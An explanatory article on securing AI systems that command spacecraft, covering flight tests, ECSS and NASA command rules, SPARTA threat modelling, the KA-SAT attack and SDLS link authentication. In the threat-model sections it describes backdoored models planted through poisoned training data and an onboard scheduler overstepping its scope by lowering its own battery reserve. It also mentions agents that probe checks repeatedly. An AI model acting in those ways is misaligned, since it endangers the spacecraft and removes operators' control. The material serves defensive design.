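# Cybersecurity and command limits for AI that controls spacecraft

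## How spacecraft are commanded, and what changes when an AI issues commands

Operators send commands to spacecraft by radio, and the spacecraft executes them and sends back data on its condition. For most of the history of spaceflight, people wrote these commands or the fixed rules that onboard software used to produce them. In October 2025 a neural network turned a small German satellite in orbit, and in the summer of 2026 two American teams announced tests in which AI software steered a satellite or chose its activities. Each of these systems held some *command authority*, the power to issue commands that the spacecraft will execute. An intruder who takes over such a system gains its authority, and a faulty system can misuse that authority without an intruder. Engineers therefore need to know where the AI sits in the chain of command and what stands between it and the hardware.

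### One command, from the control room to the wheel

An operator might want a satellite to turn so that its antenna faces a ground station. The operator works in the *ground system*, which comprises the control centre, antennas, networks and staff through which people run the spacecraft. Software there packs the order into a *telecommand*. *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards, defines a telecommand as a self-contained data item from the ground that holds one or more commands to execute on board. An antenna transmits the telecommand while the satellite is above the horizon, and a receiver on board recovers the data. The *flight software* then passes the order to the part that handles the spacecraft's orientation, called its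 *attitude*. Flight software is the conventional program that executes commands and runs the spacecraft's basic functions.

The operator has sent a target attitude but no wheel speeds, so a control loop works those out. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop on InnoCube, the German satellite mentioned above. Once a second, one software module collects the sensor readings and computes the current attitude and rate of rotation. A second module compares these with the commanded attitude and calculates a torque for each of three reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When the motor speeds a wheel up in one direction, the body of the satellite turns in the other. The operator then checks whether the turn worked using *telemetry*, the data on its condition that the spacecraft sends down.

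Everything in that loop depends on the *state estimate*, which is the spacecraft's position, speed, orientation and health as calculated by its software. The estimate can be wrong, but the software has no other information about the spacecraft's state. Thummala, Rice and Falco point out in *Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?* that actuator limits, policy checks and emergency-mode triggers also depend on the estimate.

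A command to fire a thruster travels the same route, but its effects are harder to undo. A wheel can turn the satellite back, whereas a burn uses irreplaceable propellant, and even a small change in speed can move the satellite kilometres off course over several weeks. ECSS defines a *critical telecommand* as one that activates a mission-critical function, which can permanently degrade the mission if it runs wrongly or at the wrong time. ECSS requires that no telecommand executed at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration lead to the loss of the mission. It suggests splitting a critical action into two independent commands, ARM and FIRE, so that the spacecraft acts only after executing both.

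Some commands bypass the flight software. ECSS defines *essential telecommands* as those that reach their destination without involving any onboard software, and a *high priority command* as an electrical pulse that a dedicated unit sends straight to the hardware. On a spacecraft that carries an AI, operators can also use such commands to cut power to the AI's computer, whatever its software is doing, if the designers have wired the spacecraft to allow it.

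### Commands that nobody sends in real time

Operators can talk to a satellite only while a ground station can see it, and geometry fixes how long that lasts. For a satellite at altitude $h$ above an Earth of radius $R_E$, Thummala and colleagues give the half-angle of visibility $\psi$ and the longest contact with one station as

$$\cos\psi = \frac{R_E}{R_E+h}, \qquad t_{\text{vis}} \approx \frac{2\psi}{n},$$

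where $n$ is the satellite's angular speed around its orbit. InnoCube flies at about 520 km. That makes $\psi$ about 22 degrees, the orbit about 95 minutes, and the longest pass just under 12 minutes, which agrees with the limit of roughly 12 minutes that Djebko and colleagues met in practice. With one station in view for an eighth of an orbit at best, the satellite spends the rest of its time alone.

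Operators bridge the gap with stored commands. They load telecommands in advance into what ECSS calls an *on-board operations schedule*. In the simplest form of schedule, each telecommand has a time tag, and the schedule releases it when the onboard clock reaches that time. Operators can also store whole procedures on board, including monitoring steps and conditions, and start each one with a single command.

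Faults can also need a response between passes. *Fault protection*, also called FDIR (failure detection, isolation and recovery), is the onboard logic that detects faults, isolates them and recovers from them. It compares measurements with limits or expected values, or looks for sudden changes, and responds with its own commands, such as a switch to a backup unit. ECSS requires it to cover every anticipated failure, either by acting autonomously or by notifying the ground clearly and in time. When a local repair is not enough, fault protection can put the spacecraft into *safe mode*, a minimal state that keeps it powered, warm and reachable until operators act. ECSS also requires that the spacecraft be able to sustain safe mode by itself for a period "significantly longer than the ground reaction time". If the spacecraft cannot reach safe mode conditions, the fallback is *survival mode*,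 in which the link to the ground may be intermittent and recovery very complicated.

So spacecraft issued commands to themselves long before anyone put a neural network on one. European engineers grade how much of the mission runs this way on a four-step scale. Markova (2022), in *AI in the Context of Space Autonomy*, sets out the levels as they stood in ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008), the edition that the 2025 revision replaced:

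| Level | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls normal operations in real time; the spacecraft runs time-tagged commands only for safety. |
| E2 | The ground plans operations in advance; the spacecraft executes them from an onboard schedule. |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts: events on board start autonomous operations and stored procedures. |
| E4 | The ground sets goals; the spacecraft re-plans the mission to meet them. |

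### Where an AI enters the chain

An AI can sit at several points along this route, and its position largely settles how much time anyone has to catch a mistake.

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI stays on the ground as a planner. It proposes a timeline of observations, downlinks and battery charging, which operators review and send up as ordinary telecommands. The AI has no command authority of its own, but it gains that authority in effect if operators approve its plans without reading them.

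When the same planner runs on the spacecraft, it becomes an onboard scheduler, which falls under E4. Between passes, it decides what to photograph, when to recharge and where to point. It still issues separate commands, perhaps several an hour, and software can check each one before the spacecraft executes it.

A manoeuvre designer works out the time, direction and length of a burn. It may issue very few commands, but these are the ones that use propellant and change the orbit. None of the published accounts of the three flight tests below mentions an AI firing a thruster.

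An AI that controls attitude directly operates at the deepest level of the control system. It replaces the calculation inside the control loop and sends a new torque command to the reaction wheels every second or faster. Each command is likely to look harmless on its own, but a series of them can endanger the spacecraft. This arrangement needs *run time assurance*, a monitor that corrects or replaces the controller's output when it would lead to an unsafe state.

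The E levels do not capture this difference because they grade how the mission is planned and run, with little regard to which program computes the torque. A satellite that waits for a human order before each turn but lets a neural network control the wheels could count as E1. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a low autonomy level what a spacecraft's AI can do to the hardware.

What an AI changes at any of these points is how far engineers can predict the commands. InnoCube's standard attitude controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, and its whole behaviour fits in one line:

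$$\tau = -k_p\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta q_s)\,\delta q_v - k_d\,(1+\delta q_v^{T}\delta q_v)\,\omega.$$

The torque $\tau$ opposes the pointing error (the $\delta q$ terms) and the rotation rate $\omega$, and two sets of gains, $k_p$ and $k_d$, determine how strongly. An engineer can work out the torque for any input. The neural network that replaced this formula in the tests takes in 39 numbers, passes them through three layers of 64 units each, and outputs three torques. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that such networks tend to do well on cases between their training examples and to fail on cases outside them. Nobody can list in advance every input for which the torques will be wrong.

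### What has flown

The University of Würzburg and the Technische Universität Berlin developed InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that reached orbit in January 2025. The Würzburg team trained the satellite's controller, LeLaR, entirely in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more numerical reward. The reward favoured closing in on the target orientation and penalised fast rotation. The team varied the simulated satellite from run to run, for instance by changing its moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis, so that the network would not depend on one exact model.

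The first test took place on 30 October 2025, during a pass of about nine minutes. The network brought the satellite within 1° of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds. The operators had imposed wheel-speed and torque limits after launch. The network had not been trained with these limits, so the flight software clipped its commands to fit them. The team then trained the network further, with the new limits in the simulation and a penalty for jerky commands, and used this version for the later tests.

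On 17 December, under the network's control, the satellite made seven turns in a single session, each time settling within 1° after 44 to 96 seconds. The same turns had taken 14 to 38 seconds in simulation, so the real satellite clearly behaved differently from the simulated one. Its wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands near zero speed, reported speed spikes that had not happened, and took up to 20 seconds to respond after the start of an experiment. The most impressive part of the result is that the network handled these problems without retraining.

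Two days earlier, the PD controller had met the 1° criterion on three of the same seven turns. On a second list of six different turns, the network succeeded on all six and the PD controller on two. The comparison favors the network because the strictest pointing requirement for InnoCube's main mission was only 17°, and the engineers who tuned the PD controller had not particularly emphasized performance. Djebko and colleagues present their figures as a reference and don't claim that the comparison is fair. They measured both controllers using the satellite's own gyroscopes, with no star tracker to check the readings, so the errors are relative to the satellite's estimated orientation, which may differ from its true orientation.

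The team's fallback is the Safety Cage, a separate module that runs alongside the control loop and compares telemetry with limits on wheel speed, rotation (20° per second on each axis) and other quantities. If the satellite crosses a limit, the module switches off the active controller and issues no actuator commands, rather than handing over to the PD controller. The satellite then drifts until an operator resets it. InnoCube can survive this because it has solar panels on every long side and gains power even while tumbling. A satellite that must face the Sun to survive would need a fallback that can point it. The operators also capped each unsupervised experiment at 15 minutes. No experiment triggered the Safety Cage, so it has not yet shut down a misbehaving network in orbit.

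**The AFRL test.** The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced on 28 July 2026 that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, "within a single orbit" and without human intervention (AFRL, 2026). AFRL had also trained its network by reinforcement learning, then tested it in simulation and in the laboratory before the flight. During the flight, a watchdog checked for situations outside those that engineers had verified, and guardrails monitored the vehicle's state and the network's outputs for signs of approaching a safety boundary.

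Both ran in *shadow mode*, meaning that they received live data and engineers recorded their decisions, but the spacecraft did not execute them, so neither could have stopped the network. Something else presumably could have, but AFRL does not describe it. AFRL also does not name the satellite or give the pointing accuracy or the exact duration. It considers the foundations of neural network control "now proven in orbit", but one orbit without published measurements is limited evidence for that claim.

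**The Shield AI and Sedaro test.** Hivemind is an AI pilot that the defence company Shield AI developed for aircraft. Shield AI, the simulation company Sedaro and the satellite's operator, NOVI Space, jointly announced a test of it in orbit on 24 August (Shield AI, 2026). They reported that Hivemind ran on a real satellite in low Earth orbit, which led a constellation that also included five virtual satellites. Hivemind acted as an onboard scheduler, weighing imaging tasks, spacecraft health, battery charge and pointing. Over 24 hours the satellite executed 189 commands, an average of one every seven or eight minutes. Hivemind had generated these commands, and Sedaro's software framework, SAFE, had approved them.

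This is the only one of the three tests with an approval step for individual commands, but the companies explain little about that step. They credit NOVI's operators with "verification and validation" but do not say at what stage. Sedaro's chief executive says that SAFE and its onboard simulators let operators validate decisions before execution, which could mean that a person looked at each one. The trade publication SatNews reports that Hivemind worked without real-time intervention from the ground, in which case software gave the approvals. The companies do not describe a fallback or say how many commands SAFE rejected, if any, and the 189 approvals are hard to interpret without that number.

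### Why operators cannot approve every action

The obvious safeguard would be to have a person approve each thing the AI wants to do. Contact geometry rules this out for most satellites in low orbit. Thummala and colleagues consider a fault or attack that comes to light just as the satellite passes out of contact. The telemetry that describes it has to wait about one orbit for the next pass. Analysts need time to understand it and prepare new commands, and those commands typically wait for another pass:

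$$t_{\text{response}} \ge T_{\text{orbit}} + t_{\text{analysis}} + T_{\text{orbit}}.$$

With a 96-minute orbit and one hour of analysis, this comes to 96 + 60 + 96 = 252 minutes, or 4.2 hours.

The wait can be shorter than 4.2 hours. If the station sees the satellite on every orbit, the telemetry arrives at minute 96, the analysts finish at minute 156, and they can use the pass at minute 192, after 3.2 hours. More ground stations or a relay satellite would shorten the wait further. But the wait can also be longer, because the Earth turns beneath the orbit, so a single station misses many passes, and an hour is a short time to analyze an unfamiliar fault. For an operator with few stations, 4.2 hours seems a reasonable planning figure.

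A control loop like InnoCube's sends its wheels 15,120 sets of torques in 4.2 hours, too many for a person to approve one by one even with a perfect link. At the August test's rate, a scheduler would issue about 33 commands in the same time, which a person could review in a batch at each pass. But a scheduler that waits for approval at the next pass cannot respond to a cloud over its target or a battery that charges too slowly, and such responses are much of the reason for putting it on board.

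A geostationary satellite stays in constant view with a signal delay of about a quarter of a second, so operators could approve individual planning decisions if they had the staff, but not each torque command. Signals to a deep-space probe take minutes to hours each way, so operators have to authorise long stretches of behaviour in advance.

Until the ground responds, the spacecraft runs under the rules its engineers have already loaded. If the ground needs 4.2 hours to react, then under ECSS's definition the spacecraft must be able to stay in safe mode for significantly longer than that, starting from whatever attitude, wheel speeds and battery charge the AI has left.

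## Identify who could attack the AI and by what route

The rules a spacecraft follows when out of contact can only cover the dangers its engineers foresaw. A *threat model* is their list of those dangers, including what is worth protecting, who might attack it, how they could reach it and how bad the result would be. When an AI issues some of the commands, the list also has to include harm that involves no attacker, because a faulty AI can send the same command as an intruder.

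### Assets and attackers

*Space Threat Landscape* (ENISA, 2025) provides a usable starting list. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sorts the parts of a commercial satellite system into a taxonomy, matches them to threats, and considers each phase from development to decommissioning. The early phases matter more than usual for an AI because its behaviour comes largely from data and simulators that engineers use before launch.

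An onboard AI adds to the list of assets that need protection: the model file, the training data and simulator, the goals and limits that operators send up, the measurements the model reads, and the path its commands take to the flight software. Engineers should separately list anything that can't be replaced in orbit, such as the propellant, the battery and the camera's detector, because these items determine how bad the worst case is.

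Attackers are active in the space sector. Poirier (2026) gives a rate in the title *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*. According to the *2026 Space Threat Assessment* from the ground-systems company Kratos, more than 60 groups reportedly became active after the US and Israel began operations against Iran in February 2026. *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (Bernstein, 2026) relays an estimate of the increase. These figures don't show how many attackers tried to command a spacecraft, because the sector consists largely of companies whose offices, email and cloud accounts can also be attacked.

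Sorting attackers by what they can reach is more useful for design than sorting them by who they are. An extortion gang usually gets as far as a company's business network. A state intelligence service may have the patience to go on to the control centre or a supplier. An insider already works in one of those places and has real credentials. These groups also trade with each other. Kratos describes brokers who use stolen credentials to get into aerospace companies and then sell the access, so a gang with no interest in satellites can provide access to a buyer who wants to attack them.

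### KA-SAT: valid commands with a hostile purpose

The attack of 24 February 2022 on KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband in Europe, is the standard example of an intruder using an operator's own commands. It disabled customers' modems, not the satellite. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the satellite's owner, Viasat, reports that the intruder exploited a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device meant to admit only authorised users, and reached the part of the ground network used to manage the modems. The intruder then sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, and tens of thousands of them lost their connection to the network.

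Viasat found no evidence that anyone had impaired or compromised the satellite. It kept working throughout, and its beams carried the hostile commands to the modems, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. A fifth of the wind turbines Enercon operated in Germany lost their remote control connection, according to a paper the magazine cites. The UK, the EU and the US attributed the operation to Russia.

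Accounts differ on the last step of the attack. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, notes that the security firm SentinelOne published an alternative analysis a day after Viasat's. SentinelOne had found AcidRain, a program that wipes modems and routers. BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* reports that Viasat confirmed the program was consistent with the attack. The management commands may therefore have done the damage directly or delivered a program that did it. In both accounts, the modems carried out a command from a trusted network.

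When a satellite with an onboard scheduler receives new goals from the ground, authenticating the link proves only that the sender holds the right key, which an intruder inside the control centre may also hold. An attack could also finish before operators respond. Viasat saw the first hostile traffic at 03:02 UTC, and the mass loss of modems was over by about 05:00, less than half the 4.2 hours that a low-orbit operator may need to respond to a surprise. Viasat could ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems, but a satellite in orbit is harder to replace.

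### The SPARTA catalogue

An engineer can start the list of routes from *Space Attack Research & Tactic Analysis (SPARTA)*, a public catalogue of ways to compromise a space system. The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, introduced it in 2022. The *SPARTA User Guide* defines a *tactic* as what the attacker wants at one stage, such as initial access, a *technique* as a way to get it, and a *sub-technique* as a variant of that technique. Each has a code, so IA-0007 is the compromise of a ground system to gain initial access, and IA-0007.01 is the variant in which the attacker alters a software update before operators send it to the spacecraft. The catalogue now has 87 techniques under nine tactics. It also lists countermeasures, with sample requirements that a buyer can adapt for a contract.

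Version 4.0 extended the guidance to the ground segment. In *Ground Segment Cyber Defenses*, the Aerospace Corporation asks each organisation to identify the functions that matter most to the mission, using criteria that include command authority. Functions whose compromise would have severe consequences get "Enhanced" protections in addition to the "Baseline" ones. For an AI mission, the software that uploads goals and models belongs in the Enhanced group.

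SPARTA also has an entry for AI, which MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data* reproduces under the code EX-0012.13. An attacker plants crafted examples in the training data, engineers train a model on them, and operators upload it to the spacecraft as a routine update. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, perhaps a pattern in an image. The entry covers planning software on the ground as well as models on board, so keeping the AI on the ground does not remove this route.

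SPARTA includes attack techniques that are only theoretically possible as well as ones that people have demonstrated in laboratories, hacking workshops and exercises in orbit, so a technique's SPARTA code does not prove that anyone has carried it out.

### A threat table for one satellite

Suppose a company flies an Earth-observation satellite at 500 km with a camera, reaction wheels, a small thruster and a hosted experiment that belongs to another customer. An onboard scheduler decides what to photograph, where to point, when to charge and when to send data to the ground. It has no authority over the thruster. The codes below come from SPARTA and are given only where one fits. The other entries are judgements about this invented satellite, and a real satellite would need its own assessment.

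| Route | Effect on the AI | Worst physical result | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground system (IA-0007) | The intruder uploads false goals, or bypasses the scheduler and commands the flight software directly. | A burn empties the tank or leaves the satellite in a useless orbit. | No. |
| Radio link, from a rogue ground station (IA-0008.01) | The same, if the satellite accepts the sender's commands. If it rejects them, the attacker can still jam the link, and the scheduler works on with old goals. | The same burn; with jamming alone, lost images. | The burn, no. After jamming, service resumes. |
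| Supply chain (IA-0001) | Hidden code in the scheduler or one of its libraries alters the plans. | The camera points at the Sun, which destroys its detector. | The code, yes, if the satellite still accepts updates. The detector, no. |
| Model update (IA-0007.01, EX-0012.13) | A poisoned model plans normally until a trigger appears. | The same loss of the detector, at a time the attacker chooses. | The model, yes, if an older version is on board. The detector, no. |
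| Sensor data | The scheduler plans from a false state estimate, such as a battery that seems fuller than it is. | The battery runs flat and the satellite falls silent. | Possibly not. |
| Another payload on board (LM-0001) | The hosted experiment sends forged requests, and the scheduler plans around them. | The battery runs flat. If the experiment can reach the thruster over a shared data bus, a burn. | Usually, if operators cut the experiment's power in time. A burn, no. |
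| Insider (DE-0011) | An employee with valid credentials changes the goals, the limits or the training data. | The same as for the ground system. | No. |

An attacker who controls the ground system, an accepted radio link or an insider's credentials can order a thruster burn directly, without using the AI. Denying the scheduler access to the thruster doesn't stop such an attacker. Protection against this kind of attack has to come from keys, procedures and limits in the flight software.

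An attacker who works through the scheduler gets only the scheduler's authority, which is the best argument for keeping that authority small. Control of pointing and charging is still enough to ruin a satellite. Ear (2025), in *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks*, recounts how the X-ray satellite ROSAT turned its sensor towards the Sun in 1998 and suffered permanent damage. Ear treats an intrusion at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center as confirmed but calls it debatable whether that intrusion caused the turn. The case is weak evidence of a cyberattack on a spacecraft, but it does show that a bad pointing command can cause permanent damage.

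Thummala and colleagues point out that an adversary who biases any one sensor measurement can shift the state estimate and so manipulate the onboard security logic too. For example, a rule that forbids imaging on a low battery is useless if it reads the same false charge level as the scheduler.

Burns belong in the threat model even when they are tiny. After a push of size $\Delta v$ along the direction of flight, the satellite drifts from its planned position by roughly

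$$|y(t)| \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t,$$

so a push of one millimetre per second becomes about 3.6 km in two weeks. The formula that Thummala and colleagues print, $(2\Delta v/n)(1-\cos nt)$, leaves out the steady drift and would never exceed 4 metres for this push.

The table needs one more row for a satellite in a constellation. In IA-0003, the Aerospace Corporation describes an attacker who compromises one satellite and uses the links between satellites to send its neighbours false tasks that appear to come from a trusted source. An AI that leads a group of satellites, as Hivemind led five virtual ones in the August test, would be a valuable first target.

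The table has no column for likelihood because nobody has good numbers for it. SPARTA gives most techniques notional risk scores from 1 to 25, based on likelihood and impact ratings from 1 to 5, with separate scores for systems of high, medium and low criticality. The Aerospace Corporation offers these scores as a starting point for tailoring, and Ear, who studied them in detail, agrees that they are only that. Estimating likelihood is difficult even with his data on 108 real attacks on space infrastructure, including jamming and laser attacks, because he had to infer missing steps. For ROSAT alone, he arrived at 432 plausible chains of techniques.

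Experts offer a rough order of priority. In Via Satellite's *Multi-Orbit Networks Expand the Attack Surface, But Basic Cyber Threats Remain* (2025), specialists at an industry conference called the weaknesses of software-defined satellites largely theoretical for now and worried more about easy targets. For the satellite in the table, the ground system and its credentials therefore come first. Sensor deception and poisoned models rank lower, though engineers have to deal with poisoning before they train the model.

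### Three causes of the same harmful command

SPARTA catalogues what attackers do, so it doesn't cover harmful commands that arise without an attacker. If the scheduler orders a turn that sweeps the camera across the Sun, the order has three possible causes, which require different defences.

An intruder can send a harmful command, alter the model or feed it false data. Authentication and access control can keep intruders out. If these defenses fail, an intruder can choose the worst moment to attack and look for a command that gets past the checks.

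**A model error** occurs when the AI gives a wrong command even though no one has tampered with its goals or data. For example, a neural network could command the wrong torque in response to a false reading, such as one of InnoCube's phantom wheel-speed spikes. Keys don't prevent this, because the AI is an authorised sender. Engineers can instead use tests to estimate how often the model fails under realistic conditions, then decide whether the spacecraft can tolerate that rate.

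**An agent that exceeds its authorised scope** pursues the goal it was given by means that nobody permitted. For example, a scheduler told to take as many images as possible, and able to change its own settings, might lower the battery reserve that keeps interrupting its work. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases of agents exceeding their scope on computer networks, not on spacecraft. The danger depends heavily on what the AI can access. InnoCube's neural network only outputs three torques and cannot change settings, whereas an agent that can write files and call other programs could change them in many ways.

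For the design of checks, an overreaching agent is more like an intruder than a model error, because it may keep trying variants of a command until one works. A check that lets a harmful command through once in 10,000 random cases may be acceptable against occasional mistakes, but it is a poor defence against such persistence. Limits outside the AI's control help against intruders, overreaching agents and model errors, but engineers should design them to withstand repeated attempts to get past them.

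The causes also overlap, as when an intruder biases a sensor to provoke a model error. If the spacecraft has recorded the AI's inputs, its goals and the model version, operators can start to separate the causes afterwards by rerunning the same model on the ground with the same inputs. If a deterministic model produces a different command, something else probably issued the original command or altered the software. If it produces the same command, operators still have to check whether the inputs were genuine and whether someone had poisoned the training data. This takes longer than one pass, so the spacecraft must make its first response before the diagnosis is complete.

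### Does AI make attacks on satellites easier?

Researchers at CR14, a cybersecurity research and training centre in Estonia, make the boldest version of this claim. They forecast that an AI-led attack could cause havoc in orbit in as little as two years, according to Pultarova's Space.com article *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*. Kristjan Keskküla, who heads CR14's space cyber range, argues that AI can now make decisions and devise new exploits, and that many older satellites have no cyber protection. The centre runs exercises in which one group attacks simulated satellites and another defends them. These exercises can reveal weak points, but the article reports no case of an AI taking over a real or simulated satellite.

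There is better support for the narrower claim that language models can help attackers learn how spacecraft work. Andrzej Olchawa, a space security engineer at VisionSpace, told Pultarova that understanding a spacecraft's telemetry and telecommands used to require studying thousands of technical pages, and that a language model can now do much of this work for a newcomer. Poirier, a researcher at ETH Zurich, cites a 2024 disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft that the Russian group Fancy Bear had used language models to research satellite communications and radar. That research was preparation, and Poirier told Pultarova that she knew of no AI-enabled cyberattack on a space system.

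The lack of a recorded attack is only modestly reassuring. A ground system is a computer network, much like those on which AI agents overstepped their limits in 2026, and the KA-SAT attack showed how much an intruder can do from such a network. Defenders also have AI tools. SecurityWeek's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026) describes the use of Atalanta's product Argo to demonstrate the resilience of Viasat's network.

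Faster exploitation of vulnerabilities may hurt spacecraft more than other targets because satellites are slow to patch. Security chiefs at a 2026 industry meeting told Via Satellite that attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities sooner and sooner after they are discovered, and Poirier attributes much of this to AI. Thummala and colleagues calculate that a small satellite with a 9.6 kilobit-per-second uplink and ten minutes of daily contact can receive at most 0.72 megabytes a day. At that rate, a full software image of 20 megabytes takes four weeks to upload.

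Ear suggests that the obscurity of proprietary hardware and software may have kept attackers from learning about the weaknesses of spacecraft, but warns designers never to rely on it. Attackers can now use language models to read the manuals, so a threat model should assume that the attacker already knows the command format and lacks only the keys.

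## Secure the command link, the keys and the ground system

If the keys stay secret and the spacecraft checks every command against them, an attacker can do little, even with everything else needed to send commands. Operators already have a written requirement for this check and a standard protocol that performs it. There is much less published guidance on securing the control centre, where commands originate and where a ground-based AI planner would work.

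### What NASA requires

NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (NASA-STD-1006A, 2022) has six requirements. Three fall under the heading "Maintain Command Authority". The others require projects to withstand the loss of outside navigation signals such as GPS, to report unexplained interference, and to train staff to report it. The standard applies to all NASA programmes and projects, but to contractors only as far as their contracts specify. NASA bases the command requirements partly on incidents with the command links of civil missions. It also experimented on spacecraft at the end of their missions and found those without encryption or authentication particularly vulnerable.

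Under the main requirement, projects "shall protect the command stack with encryption" that meets at least Level 1 (the lowest) of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The *command stack* is the chain from the first transmission at the operations centre to execution on the spacecraft. A project that encrypts the radio link but sends commands unprotected from the control centre to the antenna doesn't comply. Projects may use a different encryption scheme for each part of the chain.

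NASA suggests several exceptions, which a project can use only with formal approval:

- A hosted instrument has to protect only its own commands, and only until they reach the host spacecraft's operations centre. Authentication is acceptable there, though NASA prefers encryption.
- A mission more than 2 million kilometres from Earth may reduce the controls on its radio link if they would seriously burden operations and the threat is low.
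- A lower-priority mission (Category 3 with Class C or D, or equivalent) may authenticate commands without encrypting them if the spacecraft has no propulsion.
- Balloons and sounding rockets are exempt.

If the Earth-observation satellite in the threat table flew for NASA, it would not qualify for the propulsion exception because it has a thruster, regardless of the limits on its AI.

If the primary command link uses encryption, NASA requires any backup command link to use at least authentication. NASA accepts less protection on the backup because operators may need it to recover a spacecraft in trouble. On a spacecraft with an onboard AI, the backup link could carry the order to cut the AI's power, so it has to work when other systems have failed and still block unauthorized commands.

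Projects must also keep sensitive information about the command link confidential. NASA's examples include the handling of keys, the bit patterns of critical commands, and commands that bypass the flight software.

The main requirement calls for encryption, but authentication is only a recommendation in the accompanying guidance. Encryption alone hides a command but does not stop an attacker from altering it, so a reviewer should not approve a design just because it uses encryption.

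### What travels with each command

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common data formats, published the Space Data Link Security (SDLS) protocol in 2015. Until then, each mission had to develop its own protocol for link security. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains the design.

A telecommand leaves the control centre inside a *transfer frame*, a block of data whose header identifies the spacecraft and the channel. SDLS inserts a security header before the command data and a trailer after it. Only the control centre and the spacecraft do the cryptography, so the ground station between them needs no keys. An operator can therefore rent antenna time from a company it does not fully trust, because the company could delay or drop commands but could not forge them.

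Both ends of the link first need a *security association*, a one-way arrangement that fixes the algorithm, the key, the channel and the layout of the security fields. Computers on the internet usually negotiate these terms when they connect. CCSDS left negotiation out because contacts are short and the ground should keep full authority over the spacecraft. Engineers can instead load the associations before launch.

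The security header starts with a 16-bit index that tells the spacecraft which association to use, followed in the standard telecommand version by a 32-bit *sequence number*. The trailer holds a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short value that the sender computes from the frame and a secret key. In simplified form,

$$T = \mathrm{CMAC}_K(\text{channel ID} \,\|\, \text{security header} \,\|\, \text{command data}),$$

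where $K$ is a 256-bit key, $T$ is the 128-bit code, the bars mean that the items follow one another, and CMAC is an algorithm built on the widely used AES cipher. The index, sequence number and code add 22 bytes to each frame, which take about 18 milliseconds to send over a 9.6 kilobit-per-second uplink.

An attacker without the key has to guess the code. Someone who sent 1,000 forged frames a second for fifteen years would make about $4.7\times10^{11}$ attempts and have roughly a one in $10^{27}$ chance of success. With a 64-bit code, the chance would rise to about one in 39 million. The US standards institute NIST allows codes of 64 bits or fewer if the receiver limits failed attempts. CCSDS rejects such a limit for spacecraft because it could lock out the legitimate operator, and uses the longer code instead.

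### A valid frame, an altered frame and a replayed frame

Suppose the spacecraft has stored 4,120 as the last sequence number it accepted. The draft standard, CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), contains a rule that amounts to accepting a new number $s$ only if

$$N < s \le N + W,$$

where $N$ is the stored number and $W$ is a fixed window that allows for frames lost on the way. Let $W$ be 50.

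The operator sends a valid frame, number 4,121, with new imaging goals for the onboard scheduler. The spacecraft checks the frame for transmission errors and confirms that it carries the right spacecraft identifier. It then looks up the security association, computes the authentication code from the received bits and its own copy of the key, and compares the result with the code in the trailer. The codes match and 4,121 is within the accepted window, so the spacecraft stores the new number and passes the goals to the scheduler.

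Suppose an attacker alters a frame on its way to the spacecraft, changing the coordinates of an imaging target. The attacker can also correct the error-detecting checksum, because doing so requires no secret, and the frame then passes the first check. But the spacecraft computes an authentication code that doesn't match the one in the trailer. It discards the frame, keeps 4,120 as its stored number and can report the failure in telemetry.

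An attacker records a valid command frame and transmits it again an hour later. The authentication code matches because every bit is genuine, but the frame's sequence number, 4,121, is no longer higher than the stored number, so the spacecraft discards the frame. Changing the number to 4,122 doesn't help the attacker, because the code also covers the security header, which contains the number.

A sequence number shows the order of frames but not their age. If a frame never reaches the spacecraft, a recording of it remains acceptable until the spacecraft accepts a later frame or changes the key. *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (Savchenko, 2026) addresses this problem for emergency messages by adding a timestamp and rejecting any message more than two seconds old. That limit would be too strict for many commands, but operators can put an expiry time inside the authenticated data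 so that a scheduler never acts on expired goals.

A rejected frame doesn't always mean an attack. The checksum catches most radio noise, so a wrong authentication code points to an attacker, a wrong key or a memory fault. Wrong sequence numbers can occur when operators send some frames under a procedure that retransmits lost ones and send others on the same channel that bypass it. A retransmitted frame may then arrive after a frame with a higher number, and the spacecraft will count it as a security failure. CCSDS therefore advises against mixing the two types on one channel.

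SDLS also leaves the retransmission procedure's control messages unprotected, because the spacecraft processes them before its security checks. An attacker can forge these messages to disrupt a session until the operator resets the procedure. CCSDS considers this risk acceptable. For an onboard scheduler, the effect is much like jamming.

The spacecraft also needs a rule for commands that fail authentication when there is no time to consult anyone. Thummala and colleagues describe an imaging manoeuvre that is due within five minutes when its command fails a cryptographic check. Onboard logic could reject the command, accept it within tighter limits or put the spacecraft into a more conservative mode. Accepting it is hard to defend, since saving one image rarely justifies obeying an unknown sender. Whichever rule the engineers choose, the AI should not be able to override it.

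### Authentication alone or with encryption

SDLS offers three services:

| Service | Hides the command | Detects alterations | Rejects replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption alone | Yes | No | No |
| Authentication alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authenticated encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

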